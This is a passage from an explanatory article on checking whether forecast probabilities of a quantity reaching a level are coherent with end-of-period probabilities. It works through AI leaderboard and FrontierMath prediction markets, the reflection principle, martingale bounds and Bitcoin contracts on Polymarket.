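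The formula depends on three assumptions. The path is continuous, so it is at exactly L1 when it crosses. Only the current value matters for what comes next (the Markov property). The process is time-homogeneous, meaning that the same rules apply at every date, so G depends only on how much time is left.

Nobody has more than the whole period for the second part of the climb, so G(T − s) is never larger than G(T). Putting G(T) in its place inside the integral gives the bound

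F(L2,T) ≤ F(L1,T) × G(T).

The step probability from the first table can be no higher than the chance of climbing from L1 to L2 with all of the time available.

In the Arena market, traders gave a 32% chance to a climb of about 42 points, from 1508 to 1550, by the end of December. If a 50-point climb is no easier from a higher start, G(T) is at most 32% at every level. The prices should then be at most 10% for 1600 (32% of 32%), 3% for 1650 and about 1% for 1700. The actual prices were 19%, 11% and 10%. By this standard, every step above 1550 is too high, including the steps of 59% and 58% that looked ordinary.

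The fault probably lies more with the model than with the traders. In May nobody knew how fast ratings would rise that year, and a rating of 1550 would itself have been evidence of a fast year. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a fast year, in which each successive level has an 80% chance of being reached once the previous one has been, and a 75% chance of a slow year, in which each has a 10% chance. The probabilities of reaching the four levels are then 28%, 17%, 13% and 10%, close to the traders' forecasts. The chance of reaching the next level rises from 61% to 77% to 80%, because each level reached makes a fast year more likely. For such a forecaster the route to 1550 matters, so the Markov property fails, and *Stochastic instantons* warns that equations of this type are of limited use without it.

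### What jumps change

The top of a leaderboard does not glide upwards. On 20 September 2026 Arena still had 1506 as its best text rating, about where it had been in May. The Chinese technology reporter 杨 (2026), in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, an article on Google's capture of the top three places, describes what followed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took the lead on 27 September with 1509, and four days later Google's Gemini 4 Argon replaced it with 1525. That one release passed 1510 and 1520 together. (These are ratings on the default leaderboard, so they do not settle the Polymarket contracts.)

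The record must first cross 1510 no later than 1520, and now it crosses both at the same time. A record that moves only when somebody releases a better model normally crosses a level by jumping over it. *Asymptotic behaviour of first passage time distributions for subordinators* (2013) deals with an idealised case in which a random process never falls and its movements in separate periods are independent. It cites Kesten's classical result that such a process has a positive chance of landing exactly on a given level only if it also drifts steadily upwards.

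With jumps, the probability of reaching L2 has two parts:

F(L2,T) = P(the jump that passes L1 also passes L2) + P(it stops short of L2, but a later move gets there by T).

The first part needs no remaining time, because a model released on 30 December could pass both 1650 and 1700 the same day. The bound from the integral fails because G applies only to a start at exactly L1, and a jump may end far above it.

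How much this matters depends on the size of the jumps compared with the spacing of the levels. Argon beat the previous leader by 16 points, so it unsurprisingly passed two levels 10 points apart. Google's next leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, added only 3 points in October. For jumps to explain the 91% step, a release that reached 1650 would usually have to reach at least 1700 as well. No jump on the leaderboard since May has looked like that, although a trader could have believed then that such jumps were likely.

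### Implausible is not the same as incoherent

Critics can fairly object that these checks rely on an unstated model. A forecaster who gives 11% for 1650 and 10% for 1700 has not made contradictory forecasts. Anyone who objects to them is assuming that one stretch of 50 points is much like another, or that ratings move in small steps, and the forecaster may have thought harder about AI than the person objecting. Banks face the same difficulty when they estimate the chance that a borrower ever defaults from the chance of default within a year. Open Risk Manual's *How to Estimate Lifetime PD from 12 month PD* says that this requires extra assumptions, which may or may not be realistic, and that a flat hazard rate is a common one. The assumptions behind the ceilings of 10%, 3% and 1% above were less believable than the prices those ceilings ruled out.

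The objection does not undermine the step, however, because the 91% follows by division from the forecaster's own 11% and 10%. A critic needs no model of AI progress to ask whether the forecaster believes it. If the forecaster does, the two can argue about breakthroughs. If the forecaster says the figure is about 60%, the three probabilities are inconsistent, since 60% of 11% is 6.6%, not 10%. A bettor could then make a Dutch book against the forecaster, using a bet on 1700 that is called off if no model reaches 1650.

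A complaint based on a model is stronger if it holds under different assumptions. The complaint about the 91% step holds up fairly well. Uncertainty about the pace of progress could explain the 59% and 58% steps, but not this one. In any mixture of fast and slow years like the one above, however many speeds it includes, the third gap between prices must be at least the square of the second gap, divided by the first. The first two gaps were 13 and 8 points, so the third should have been at least about 5. It was 1, and rounding can't account for the difference, though large jumps still could. The complaint about the doubling of the hazard for 1550 is much weaker, because a five-point error in one thinly traded price is enough to remove the doubling.

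The 11% and 10% forecasts are coherent, unlike the pair of exam forecasts, so a critic is entitled only to ask for a reason. An automatic repair of the sort described later should leave such a pair unchanged.

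## What an end-of-period distribution implies about reaching a level

Forecasters often give probabilities for a quantity's value on a final date, such as a share price at the end of the year, but not for its path until then. Those probabilities still limit what they can coherently say about whether the quantity will reach a given level along the way. If the quantity cannot fall, the probability that it reaches the level equals the probability that it ends at or above it.

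### The lower bound

If a quantity is at or above L on the final date, it has reached L by then. So

F(L,T) ≥ P(X(T) ≥ L).

Moontower's *Prediction Market Arbitrage*, a blog post about options trading, discusses a Kalshi contract on Bitcoin hitting $250,000, which traders priced at 9% when Bitcoin stood at $89,000 and 2027 was 13 months away. With a volatility of 55% a year and lognormal prices, the target is

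ln(250/89) / (0.55 × √(13/12)) = 1.80

standard deviations away, which leaves a 3.6% chance of ending above it. The contract passes the test, since 9% is more than 3.6%. At a price of 2% it would have failed, and anyone who accepted the 3.6% could have called it too cheap without an opinion on Bitcoin's path.

Options prices also give end-of-period probabilities directly. Suppose a trader buys an option that pays the amount by which Bitcoin ends above $240,000, and sells the same kind of option at $260,000. The pair pays nothing if Bitcoin ends below $240,000 and $20,000 if it ends above $260,000. If the pair costs $700, the market's probability that Bitcoin ends above the midpoint of $250,000 is roughly 700/20,000, or 3.5%.

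With forecasts for several dates, the reach probability must be at least as large as the largest of them:

F(L,T) ≥ the largest P(X(t) ≥ L) over all listed dates t up to T.

For example, a forecaster gives a share a 20% chance of closing at $100 or more at the end of March, 35% at the end of June and 25% at the end of September. The chance of reaching $100 by the end of September must then be at least 35%, even though the September figure is lower. A forecaster who puts it at 30% is open to a Dutch book. A bettor can buy a contract for $30 that pays $100 if the share reaches $100 by the end of September, and sell one for $35 that pays $100 if the share closes at $100 or more at the end of June. Whenever the bettor owes $100 on the June contract, the other contract pays $100, so the bettor gains at least $5.

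The three figures imply no lower bound higher than 35%. Adding them to get 80% could count some futures more than once, because the share might also be above $100 in June in every future where it is above $100 in March or September. To raise the bound, the forecaster has to say how much these futures overlap. If the share was below $100 in June in half of the September cases, the bound becomes 35% plus 12.5%, or 47.5%.

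The figures also don't set an upper limit below 100% on the probability of reaching $100, because the share price could touch $100 on some day between the listed dates in every possible future. Setting such a limit requires an assumption about how prices move.

### The chance of still being there

The gap between reaching a level and ending above it depends on one more number:

P(X(T) ≥ L) = F(L,T) × P(X(T) ≥ L, given that L was reached by T).

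The identity holds because ending at or above L requires having reached it. For Bitcoin, dividing 3.6% by 9% gives 40%. Someone who accepted both figures would have to believe that if Bitcoin reached $250,000, it would have a 40% chance of ending the period at or above that price.

The probability of ending the period above a level equals the probability of reaching it multiplied by the probability of ending above it once it is reached, so any two of these numbers determine the third. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of reaching a level, a 50% chance of ending above it once it is reached and a 20% chance of ending above it overall has made a mistake, because the first two numbers imply an overall chance of 15%.

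The identity and the lower bound both assume that ending at L counts as reaching it, and differences in wording can break that assumption. If the end-of-period question asks for "at least $100" and the reach question asks for "above $100", a share that ends the period at its peak of exactly $100 satisfies only the first. Late results cause a similar problem. In one of Manifold's markets on AI scores, discussed below, the judge can count a model that came out in 2026 even if it was evaluated after the year ended. A reach contract that closed at midnight on 31 December would exclude that score, so the year-end question could coherently have the higher probability.

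### Quantities that cannot fall

A record quantity is one that cannot fall, such as the best score to date. It always equals its own running maximum, so once it reaches a level it is certain to be there on the final date. The last factor in the identity is 1, and

F(L,T) = P(X(T) ≥ L).

A distribution for "best score on 31 December" therefore gives the probability of reaching every level by 31 December.

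A fluctuating quantity can fall back after reaching a level, and then the end-of-period distribution gives only the lower bound.

| Quantity | Kind | What a later event can do |
|---|---|---|
| Best benchmark score to date | Record | A weaker new model leaves the old score standing |
| Largest training run so far | Record | A smaller run leaves the old one the largest |
| Price of a share or a coin | Fluctuating | Sellers can push it back down |
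| Market share | Fluctuating | A competitor can win customers |
| Rating of the current leader | Fluctuating | New votes or a new calculation can lower it |
| Training compute of the currently best model | Fluctuating | A new leader may have used less compute |

The last row differs from the second, although both concern the compute behind leading models. The best model changes often, and each new one comes from a different training run, which need not be larger than the previous leader's. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one measure, has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

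On some rankings, the leader can change even when no new model is added. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes an analysis by researchers at MIT and IBM in which removing two of 57,477 votes swapped first and second place on Arena's chatbot ranking. Such a swap would barely change the top rating, but it could greatly change the compute of the top-ranked model.

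The wording of a question can also turn a fluctuating quantity into a record. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* counts a company as one that "outperforms the S&P" only if it is ahead at the end of the year, which makes this an end-of-period question. Another item, on whether Metaculus will predict artificial general intelligence before 2030, is met if the estimate is before 2030 at any point in the year. That estimate can move in both directions, but its earliest value so far can only get earlier. A third item is whether Epoch AI will estimate that "there has been" a training run above a given size. The largest run so far is a record quantity, although Epoch AI could still revise its estimate of that run's size.

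### Whether Arena ratings really fall

The current leader's rating is the least obvious of the fluctuating quantities, since a chatbot's rating can drop without the chatbot getting worse. Arena recalculates its estimates as votes come in. The weekly lists for autumn 2026 show what happened to two models that had recently taken first place, one on the text leaderboard and the other on the leaderboard for building web pages. The October figures come from a weekly list by Arena, and the November figures come from IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's series on the rankings.

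| Week ending | Gemini 4 Argon, text | Votes | Claude Fable 5.2, web pages | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 October | 1525 ± 9 | 4,892 | – | – |
| 15 November | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1838 ± 21 | 1,215 |
| 22 November | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 | 1824 ± 16 | 2,042 |
| 29 November | 1520 ± 5 | 28,856 | 1822 ± 15 | 2,159 |

Argon lost five points as its votes grew almost sixfold. The top rating on the text leaderboard was no lower in November, because another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had passed Argon with 1526. On the web-page leaderboard, the top rating fell. Claude Fable 5.2 was first in all three November lists, and IT之家 noted that its rating dropped 14 points in one week. A contract on the leader reaching 1830 in November would have paid, but one on the leader being at 1830 or more in the month's last list would not.

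These drops are within the margins of error, so they are not evidence that either model became worse. But contracts usually pay out on the displayed score, and there is reason to expect a new leader's first score to be too high. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately on Arena and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release. Picking the highest of many noisy scores favours versions that were lucky as well as good, so their scores tend to fall as new votes arrive.

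Arena, then called LMArena, disputed the size of this effect. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to zero with more data. Even a temporary boost of 11 points is enough to lift a new leader over a threshold before its score falls back. Argon's five points could also be due to chance. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of any model it tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in.

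Arena also changes which votes count. In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes cast since the start of that month. When it overhauled its data processing in January, it warned that scores based on fewer votes could move more. Carbon's total fell from 4,273 votes in the list for 15 November to 4,255 two weeks later, according to IT之家, presumably because Arena's filters had removed some. Retiring models from the voting may also disturb the ratings. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had quietly retired 205 of 243 public models, and argued that this can violate the assumptions behind its statistical model.

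For a level within a few points of the current leader, the reach probability could therefore be well above the end-of-period probability.

### A bucket market on FrontierMath

The equality for record quantities is useful because many markets offer contracts on ranges of a final score but none on reaching a level. One example is Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, which covers the highest reported accuracy by the end of 2026 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The table shows the February 2026 prices and the reach probabilities calculated by adding the price of each range to the prices of all the ranges above it. The last column shows the reach probabilities calculated from the May prices.

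| Best score at the end of 2026 | Price in February | Chance of reaching the bottom of the range, February | The same chance, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 1% | – | – |
| 30–40% | 4% | 99% | 99% |
| 40–50% | 11% | 95% | 96% |
| 50–60% | 23% | 84% | 88% |
| 60–70% | 26% | 61% | 73% |
| 70–80% | 22% | 35% | 43% |
| 80–90% | 9% | 13% | 16% |
| 90% or more | 4% | 4% | 4% |

For example, the February chance of reaching 70% was 22 + 9 + 4, or 35%. For a level inside a range, the prices give only limits, so the chance of reaching 75% was between 13% and 35%.

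The sums match "at or above" exactly because each range includes its lower end and excludes its upper end, so a score of exactly 50% belongs to the 50–60% range. This could have mattered at 50%, because the tier then had 48 private problems and 24 correct answers make exactly 50%. No whole number of correct answers gives exactly 30%, 40%, 60%, 70%, 80% or 90%.

Unlike prices on a threshold ladder, prices for ranges always produce reach probabilities in the right order, as long as none is negative and they sum to 100%. They can still conflict with prices in another market. If a separate contract on reaching 80% had traded at 20% in February, under the same terms, a bettor could have sold it for 20 cents and bought the top two ranges for 13 cents, and the payouts would have cancelled whatever the score.

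Known facts are a further check, and they make the lowest range, "under 30%", look suspicious. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reported that the model had already solved 15 of the 48 problems in January, a score of 31%. If the best score could not fall, "under 30%" was impossible in February and should have had a price of zero. But the best score could fall if the scoring changed. The market's rules let the judge adjust or disqualify scores if a model had seen the problems in training, and move to a new version of the test if Epoch AI, which runs it, released one of comparable difficulty. A price of 1% for that possibility is defensible, but in a play-money market with 24 traders it may also mean that nobody bothered to correct it.

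New scores soon made the February prices out of date. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and by May the traders had raised their estimate of the chance of reaching 60% from 61% to 73%. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. That score was on a second version of the test, for which Epoch AI had corrected 12 of the tier's problems and removed 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A separate Manifold contract on reaching 80% was priced at 98.9% that month. A model OpenAI released in September scored 98%, according to the company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

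Unless the judge rejects that result, the market will settle in the top range, to which traders gave 4% in February. A single 4% event doesn't show that the traders were badly calibrated. Their May prices, which were coherent like those in February, are stronger evidence of poor calibration. Traders still gave the top range 4%, and gave only 16% to reaching 80%, about a month before the release of a model that would score 88%.

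### Medians and percentiles for successive dates

Some forecasters give a median and a few other percentiles for each date. The 90th percentile is the lowest value that the quantity has at least a 90% chance of not exceeding, and the other percentiles are defined the same way. For every kind of quantity, the percentiles on any one date must be in order, with the 90th no lower than the median, so percentile curves drawn over time may touch but may not cross.

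Forecasts of a record quantity must pass a second test: no percentile may fall as the target date moves later. If a forecaster's 90th percentile for the best score so far is 85 in June and 80 in December, the forecasts are inconsistent. The December figure means that the best score in December has at least a 90% chance of being 80 or less. The best score in June cannot be higher than the one in December, so it also has at least a 90% chance of being 80 or less. The 90th percentile for June must therefore be at most 80, not 85.

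Percentiles from bucket markets need an assumption about how probability spreads within each range. If it spreads evenly, the February prices put the median for the end of 2026 at about 64% and the 90th percentile at about 83%. An earlier market, Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, covered the end of 2025, and its prices in October of that year give a median of about 19% and a 90th percentile of about 50%. Both figures rise with the date, as they should. (Had one of them fallen, the four months between the two sets of prices could have explained it.)

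This test is most likely to reveal an error when a forecaster's uncertainty range widens in both directions over time. For example, a forecaster might give a median of 60 for June, with an 80% range from 50 to 70, and a median of 65 for December, with a range from 45 to 85. These forecasts are incoherent for a best score to date because the 10th percentile drops from 50 to 45. The best score can't fall, so if it has a 90% chance of being at least 50 in June, it has at least that chance in December. The same forecasts could be coherent for a share price, which can fall. To correct the error, the forecaster can raise the lower end for December or reduce the lower end for June, until December's is at least as high as June's. If a model has already scored 55, neither range can start below 55.

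## How much likelier is reaching a level than ending above it

If a quantity can fall back after reaching a level, the probability of reaching the level is at least the probability of ending the period above it, and how much higher it should be depends on how the quantity moves. Under the standard model of a randomly moving price, reaching a level is exactly twice as likely as ending above it. The much weaker assumption that the quantity has no predictable trend limits the reach probability to a range but doesn't fix the ratio.

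### Mirrored paths

Brownian motion is the usual mathematical model of a quantity that wanders continuously. Its change over any period follows a normal distribution, with a variance proportional to the length of the period, and does not depend on earlier changes. Without drift, rises and falls of the same size are equally likely. For such a quantity, starting below L,

P(M(T) ≥ L) = 2 × P(X(T) ≥ L).

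This is the reflection principle. Each path that reaches L by the deadline has a mirror image that is identical until the first crossing, then falls whenever the original rises and rises whenever it falls, by the same amount. The two paths are equally likely because, after the crossing, rises and falls of the same size are equally likely. If one path ends above L, the other ends below it, so half the paths that reach L end above it. (Ending exactly at L has probability zero.) Every path that ends above L has reached it, so the probability of reaching L is twice the probability of ending above it.

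A driftless Brownian motion that reaches a level has a 50% chance of ending above it.

Nordahl, Ihrfelt and Hultgren (2026), in *What price will Bitcoin hit in 2025?*, make the argument with two investors. One holds a contract that pays $1 if a price touches $100. The other holds two contracts that each pay $1 if the price ends above $100. If the price never touches $100, neither investor gets anything. If it does, the first investor collects $1, and the second can sell both contracts for 50 cents each, since each now has an even chance of paying. Both investors always receive the same amount, so their positions should cost the same.

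The probability that Bitcoin would end the period above $250,000 was 3.6%, so the reflection principle gives a probability of about 7.1% that it would reach that level at some point during the period. Traders had priced the contract on reaching it at 9%.

### Drift

Suppose that the quantity also drifts by μ per unit of time. Write σ for its volatility, b for the distance L − X(0), and Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Then

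P(M(T) ≥ L) = Φ((μT − b)/(σ√T)) + exp(2μb/σ²) × Φ((−μT − b)/(σ√T)).

The term before the plus sign is the probability of ending above L, and the term after it is the probability of reaching L and then ending below it. The derivation of the second term starts from the driftless case. Adding a drift multiplies the chance of each path by a correction, exp(μx/σ² − μ²T/(2σ²)), which depends only on the path's total change, x. Mirroring exchanges an ending at x for one at 2b − x, which has a different correction. Adding up the corrected chances of all the paths that reach L and end below it gives the second term, with its exponential factor. When μ = 0, the two terms are equal, so reaching L is twice as likely as ending above it.

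The table shows a level one standard deviation above the start, where the standard deviation is that of the change by the deadline.

| Expected change by the deadline, in standard deviations | Ends above | Reaches | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 84.1% | 91.5% | 1.09 |
| +1 | 50.0% | 66.8% | 1.34 |
| +0.5 | 30.9% | 49.0% | 1.59 |
| 0 | 15.9% | 31.7% | 2.00 |
| −0.5 | 6.7% | 18.0% | 2.70 |
| −1 | 2.3% | 9.0% | 3.97 |

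The ratio of the chance of reaching a level to the chance of ending above it is one divided by the chance that the quantity ends above the level once it has reached it. An upward drift makes that last chance greater than a half, so the ratio is between 1 and 2. The ratio is above 2 if the drift is downward, because the chance is then less than a half.

Analysts usually model the logarithm of a price as Brownian motion, because prices move in percentages. A 25% rise and a 20% fall are equal and opposite on a logarithmic scale, but if they are equally likely, the price gains 2.5% on average. To keep the expected price constant, the logarithm has to drift down by σ²/2 per unit of time. A share that has just touched $100 therefore has slightly less than an even chance of ending above it, which makes the two investors' holdings unequal.

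The effect depends on the horizon. The next table compares the $250,000 contract with 13 months to go and a one-standard-deviation rise, about 17%, within one month. Both cases assume a volatility of 55% a year and a zero interest rate.

| Calculation | $250,000 within 13 months | 17% rise within a month |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the end-of-period probability, logarithm driftless | 7.1% | 31.7% |
| Exact reach probability, price driftless | 4.1% | 29.3% |
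| Twice the end-of-period probability, price driftless | 3.7% | 28.0% |

Nordahl and colleagues use the calculation in the last row but advise against it for horizons beyond about two weeks. They blame interest rates, but the table shows an error even when the rate is zero. For the month-long contract, a forecaster who simply doubles is off by two or three points at most. For the long contract, the error depends more on which probability the forecaster doubles than on the doubling itself.

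### Jumps and occasional checks

Mirroring works only if the path is at exactly L when it crosses. If L is 100 and a jump carries the quantity from 95 to 104, the quantity then has a better than even chance of ending above L. As long as rises and falls of each size are equally likely and separate moves are independent, jumps can therefore lower the ratio below 2 but not raise it above 2. In the extreme case, the only move comes from a single announcement on the final day, and the ratio is 1.

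This comparison holds the end-of-period distribution fixed. Adding jumps to a model without reducing its ordinary volatility widens that distribution, which raises the probability of both reaching the level and ending above it. That is probably what happened when Nordahl and colleagues simulated Polymarket's contract on Bitcoin reaching $150,000 in 2025. Their simulated probability was on average 11.6 points below the market price without jumps and 3.5 points above it with about 50 jumps a year. They had estimated the ordinary volatility from all hourly price changes, including large ones, before adding the jumps, so the closer match is weak evidence that jumps themselves matter. They concede that the model captures extra variance more than distinct shocks.

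Infrequent checks have a similar effect. A judge who checks the quantity only now and then may miss a crossing between checks, and by the time the judge sees one, the quantity is usually some way above L. For a driftless Brownian motion over one year and a level one standard deviation above the start, the reach probability is 31.7% with continuous checks, about 30% with daily checks, 25% with monthly checks and 18.5% with checks only at mid-year and at the end. With a single check at the end, it is 15.9%, the end-of-period probability. A contract that counts only daily closing prices should therefore cost a little less than one that counts every trade.

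### Bounds for any quantity without a trend

Few people would be confident that a price follows an exact Brownian motion, but many would accept that it is roughly a martingale, a quantity whose expected future value, given present knowledge, equals its present value. A martingale's volatility can change over time and depend on its history in any way.

If it also cannot go below zero, then

P(M(T) ≥ L) ≤ X(0)/L.

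An investor who buys the asset today, sells it when it first reaches L, and otherwise holds it until T has expected proceeds of X(0), because no timing rule changes a martingale's expected value. The proceeds are at least L if the asset reaches L and never negative otherwise, so L times the probability of reaching L cannot exceed X(0). This is called Doob's or Ville's inequality. For Bitcoin at $89,000, it limits the probability of reaching $250,000 to at most 35.6%. The bound is loose because it must also hold for an asset that will either climb to $250,000 or become worthless.

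A forecaster who has also given an end-of-period distribution has ruled out most such assets, which permits a tighter bound. Choose any number K below L. Write (x)⁺ for x when x is positive and zero otherwise, and let R equal 1 if the path reaches L by T and 0 if it does not. On every path,

R ≤ (X(T) − K)⁺/(L − K) + R × (L − X(T))/(L − K).

If the path never reaches L, the left side is 0 and the right side is at least 0. If the path reaches L, the right side is at least (X(T) − K + L − X(T))/(L − K), which is 1. So the inequality holds for every path, and showing this requires no probabilities. *On joint distributions of the maximum, minimum and terminal value* (Cox and Obłój, 2015) takes the inequality from *Robust Hedging of Barrier Options* (Brown, Hobson and Rogers, 2001).

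The next step is to take expected values on both sides. For a continuous martingale the last term has an expected value of zero, because the quantity is at exactly L when it first crosses and its expected value from then on stays at L. If it jumps over L, its expected value after the crossing is more than L, so the term is negative and the bound still holds. That leaves E[(X(T) − K)⁺]/(L − K) as an upper bound for every K. The best bound uses the K that makes it smallest:

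P(M(T) ≥ L) ≤ the smallest value, over K below L, of E[(X(T) − K)⁺]/(L − K).

Setting K to zero gives back X(0)/L for a quantity that cannot be negative.

The formula's bound is the total probability of the top slice of futures, ranked by final value, whose average final value is exactly L. The futures in which a martingale reaches L must have an average final value of at least L, and no set of futures larger than this slice can have so high an average.

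For a traded asset, a price that violates the same inequality allows a Dutch book. Tsuzuki (2014), in *No-Arbitrage Bounds on Two One-Touch Options*, sets out the trades. Suppose a share costs $80, and an option that pays the amount by which it ends above $60 costs $24. With L at $100 and K at $60, the bound is 24/40, or 60%. If someone will pay 65 cents for a contract that pays $1 when the share touches $100, a trader can sell it and spend 60 cents on one-fortieth of an option. If the share touches $100, the trader sells one-fortieth of a share short. The option and the short sale will then be worth at least $1 together at the deadline, which covers the contract. The trader keeps at least 5 cents, before costs, whatever the share does.

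The upper bound predates its use in finance. Henry-Labordère, Obłój and colleagues (2016), in *The Maximum Maximum of a Martingale with Given n Marginals*, trace it to Blackwell and Dubins's *A Converse to the Dominated Convergence Theorem* (1963), Dubins and Gilat (1978), and Azéma and Yor (1979). These earlier mathematicians also proved that the bound is sharp, meaning that some martingale with the given end-of-period distribution attains it. Cox and Obłój note that a single martingale attains it at all levels. A threshold ladder with every probability at its upper bound is therefore coherent.

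### The lower bound and a worked example

For continuous paths, the probability of reaching the level also has a lower bound that is higher than the probability of ending above it. Brown and colleagues showed that simple trades profit when a market price is above the upper bound or below the lower one.

The reasoning again concerns averages. If the path is continuous, the futures in which the quantity reaches L must have an average final value of exactly L. They include all the futures that end at or above L, whose average is higher than L. Some futures that end below L must therefore belong to the set as well, to bring the average down. The smallest number that will do it are those with the very lowest final values. In symbols, the reach probability is at least the largest value, over K below L, of

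P(X(T) ≥ L) + (E[(X(T) − L)⁺] − E[(K − X(T))⁺])/(L − K).

The lower bound fails if the quantity can jump, because it might then stay constant until the last moment and jump to its final value without passing through L.

If a martingale's final value is normally distributed around its present value, it has a 15.9% chance of ending above a level one standard deviation up. The upper bound on its chance of reaching that level is 38.1%, because the top 38.1% of final values, those more than 0.30 standard deviations above the present value, average one standard deviation above it. The lower bound is 18.4%. The 15.9% of final values above the level average 1.53 standard deviations above the present value, and including the bottom 2.5%, those more than 1.96 standard deviations below it, brings the average down to 1.

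| Assumption about the path | Probability of reaching the level |
|---|---|
| None | 15.9% to 100% |
| Martingale, jumps allowed | 15.9% to 38.1% |
| Continuous martingale | 18.4% to 38.1% |
| Driftless Brownian motion | 31.7% |

If a forecaster accepts this end-of-period distribution and sees no trend, giving a 45% chance of reaching the level is an error under any assumption about volatility. A 22% chance is possible, but the path would have to behave strangely. At the lower bound, a quantity that reaches the level must either end above it or crash to almost two standard deviations below the start. At the upper bound, a quantity that reaches the level never ends much below it, and one that misses the level turns down before getting there.

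Brown and colleagues call their bounds fairly tight in some examples, while Tsuzuki finds bounds of this type rather wide. In Tsuzuki's example, a currency stands at 1.00, the level is 1.05 and the deadline is three months away. A standard model with randomly changing volatility gives a 46.1% chance of reaching the level. The bounds are 31.5% and 60.9%, so checking a forecast against them would catch only gross mistakes.

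Further forecasts narrow the range. If the same model also forecasts a 39.0% chance of reaching 1.06, the lower bound on the chance of reaching 1.05 rises from 31.5% to 40.5%. The ordering rule alone would raise it to 39.0%, and the martingale assumption adds the other 1.5 percentage points. The upper bound does not improve here.

End-of-period distributions for earlier dates can also tighten the upper bound on the probability of reaching the level. Henry-Labordère and colleagues derive the sharp bound for any number of dates, under some technical conditions. They also note that a martingale can fit the distributions only if every date has the same expected value and, for each K, E[(X(t) − K)⁺] does not fall as t moves later. Loosely, uncertainty must not shrink over time. If a forecaster's distributions for a share price are normal and centred on $100, with a standard deviation of $10 in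 June and $8 in December, the forecaster must expect the price to be pulled back towards $100 after June, and can't also call it a martingale.

No argument from the same forecasts can improve the sharp bounds, because some martingale attains each of them. Acciaio, Beiglböck and colleagues (2013), in *A Model-Free Version of the Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing*, proved a general version of this for assets that trade on finitely many dates. They showed that, under mild conditions, the highest expected payout under any martingale consistent with option prices equals the lowest cost of trades that cover the payout on every path.

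### Bitcoin contracts on Polymarket

Polymarket offers both end-of-period and reach contracts on Bitcoin, and end-of-period probabilities can be estimated independently from prices in the active Bitcoin options market. In *Are Decentralized Prediction Markets Efficient?*, Fabi, Marfè and colleagues compared the two markets for 255 contracts between March 2024 and May 2025.

| Contract | Pays if Bitcoin | Mean correlation with option-based probability |
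|---|---|---|
| Above | ends above a level | 0.97 |
| Range | ends between two levels | 0.83 |
| Reach | rises to a level at any time | 0.79 |
| Dip | falls to a level at any time | 0.73 |

(The table follows the written abstract. In the slides for a January 2026 talk on the study, *Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, the histograms for the last two contracts carry conflicting labels, so it is not certain which of them has the weaker correlation.)

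The researchers conclude that traders price simple contracts well and path-dependent ones less well. Their figures give some reason for caution. Range contracts depend only on the final price, yet their correlation of 0.83 is much closer to that of the reach contracts than to that of the above contracts. Most of the drop in correlation is therefore between two types of contract that don't depend on the path. Correlation also doesn't detect a constant error, since prices that were always five points too high would still correlate perfectly.

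A bigger difficulty is that option prices for one date do not reveal reach probabilities. Fabi and colleagues had to add a model of the path, and they chose the reflection principle. Their benchmark for both reach and dip contracts is

2 × Φ(−|ln(L/X(0))|/(σ√T)),

which is the calculation in the top row of the earlier table, with the volatility that options imply at level L. A gap between this number and the market price may be the traders' error or the formula's. For a one-month contract one standard deviation away, at 55% volatility, the formula gives 31.7% in both directions. If the price itself has no drift, the exact figures are 29.3% for a rise and 34.3% for a fall. Traders who priced both contracts perfectly would seem to undervalue the rise and overvalue the fall. The martingale range would be a fairer test, because a price outside it is wrong under any trendless, continuous path.

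The finding about extreme levels is more robust. Fabi and colleagues report that traders persistently paid more than the near-zero benchmark for contracts on Bitcoin reaching $200,000 or falling below $40,000. The reflection principle can explain little of this excess. With a normal distribution, a martingale's chance of reaching a level is at most 2.4 times its chance of ending beyond it when the level is one standard deviation away. That limit rises to 2.6 times at three standard deviations and approaches 2.7 further out. Fatter tails allow a somewhat larger multiple, but if options put the chance of ending above $200,000 at one in ten thousand, no plausible multiple would raise that to 1%. However, the volatilities for such remote levels come from a curve the researchers fitted across option prices, so the near-zero benchmark is partly an estimate.

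The researchers suggest that traders overweight small probabilities or follow exciting stories. In their slides, they add that reach contracts looked more overpriced after Bitcoin had risen and when volatility was low, which fits that explanation. Another possible cause, and a simpler one, is that few people will bother to correct such prices, because selling a worthless contract for one cent ties up 99 cents until the deadline.

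*The informational content of prediction markets* (2026), a master's thesis from Aalborg University, is more favourable to the traders. It covers 258 monthly contracts on Bitcoin reaching a level, from October 2024 to March 2026. A simple barrier formula explained over 95% of the variation in price between contracts, and a calibration test did not reject the hypothesis that the prices were unbiased forecasts. Contract prices were lower than the formula's results when it used the volatility implied by options, and closer to them when it used the volatility of actual price movements. The thesis attributes this to the premium that option buyers pay for protection against volatility. If so, traders who disagree with an option-based benchmark may be right.

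The thesis and the study by Fabi and colleagues can both be correct, because a formula can explain most of the difference between likely and unlikely levels and still miss small errors at the extremes. The 258 contracts in the calibration test also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because all the contracts in a month depend on the same Bitcoin price. Together, the studies support doubling as a decent rule of thumb for month-long contracts on a liquid price, but give no reason to trust it to within a couple of points.

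### Quantities with a trend

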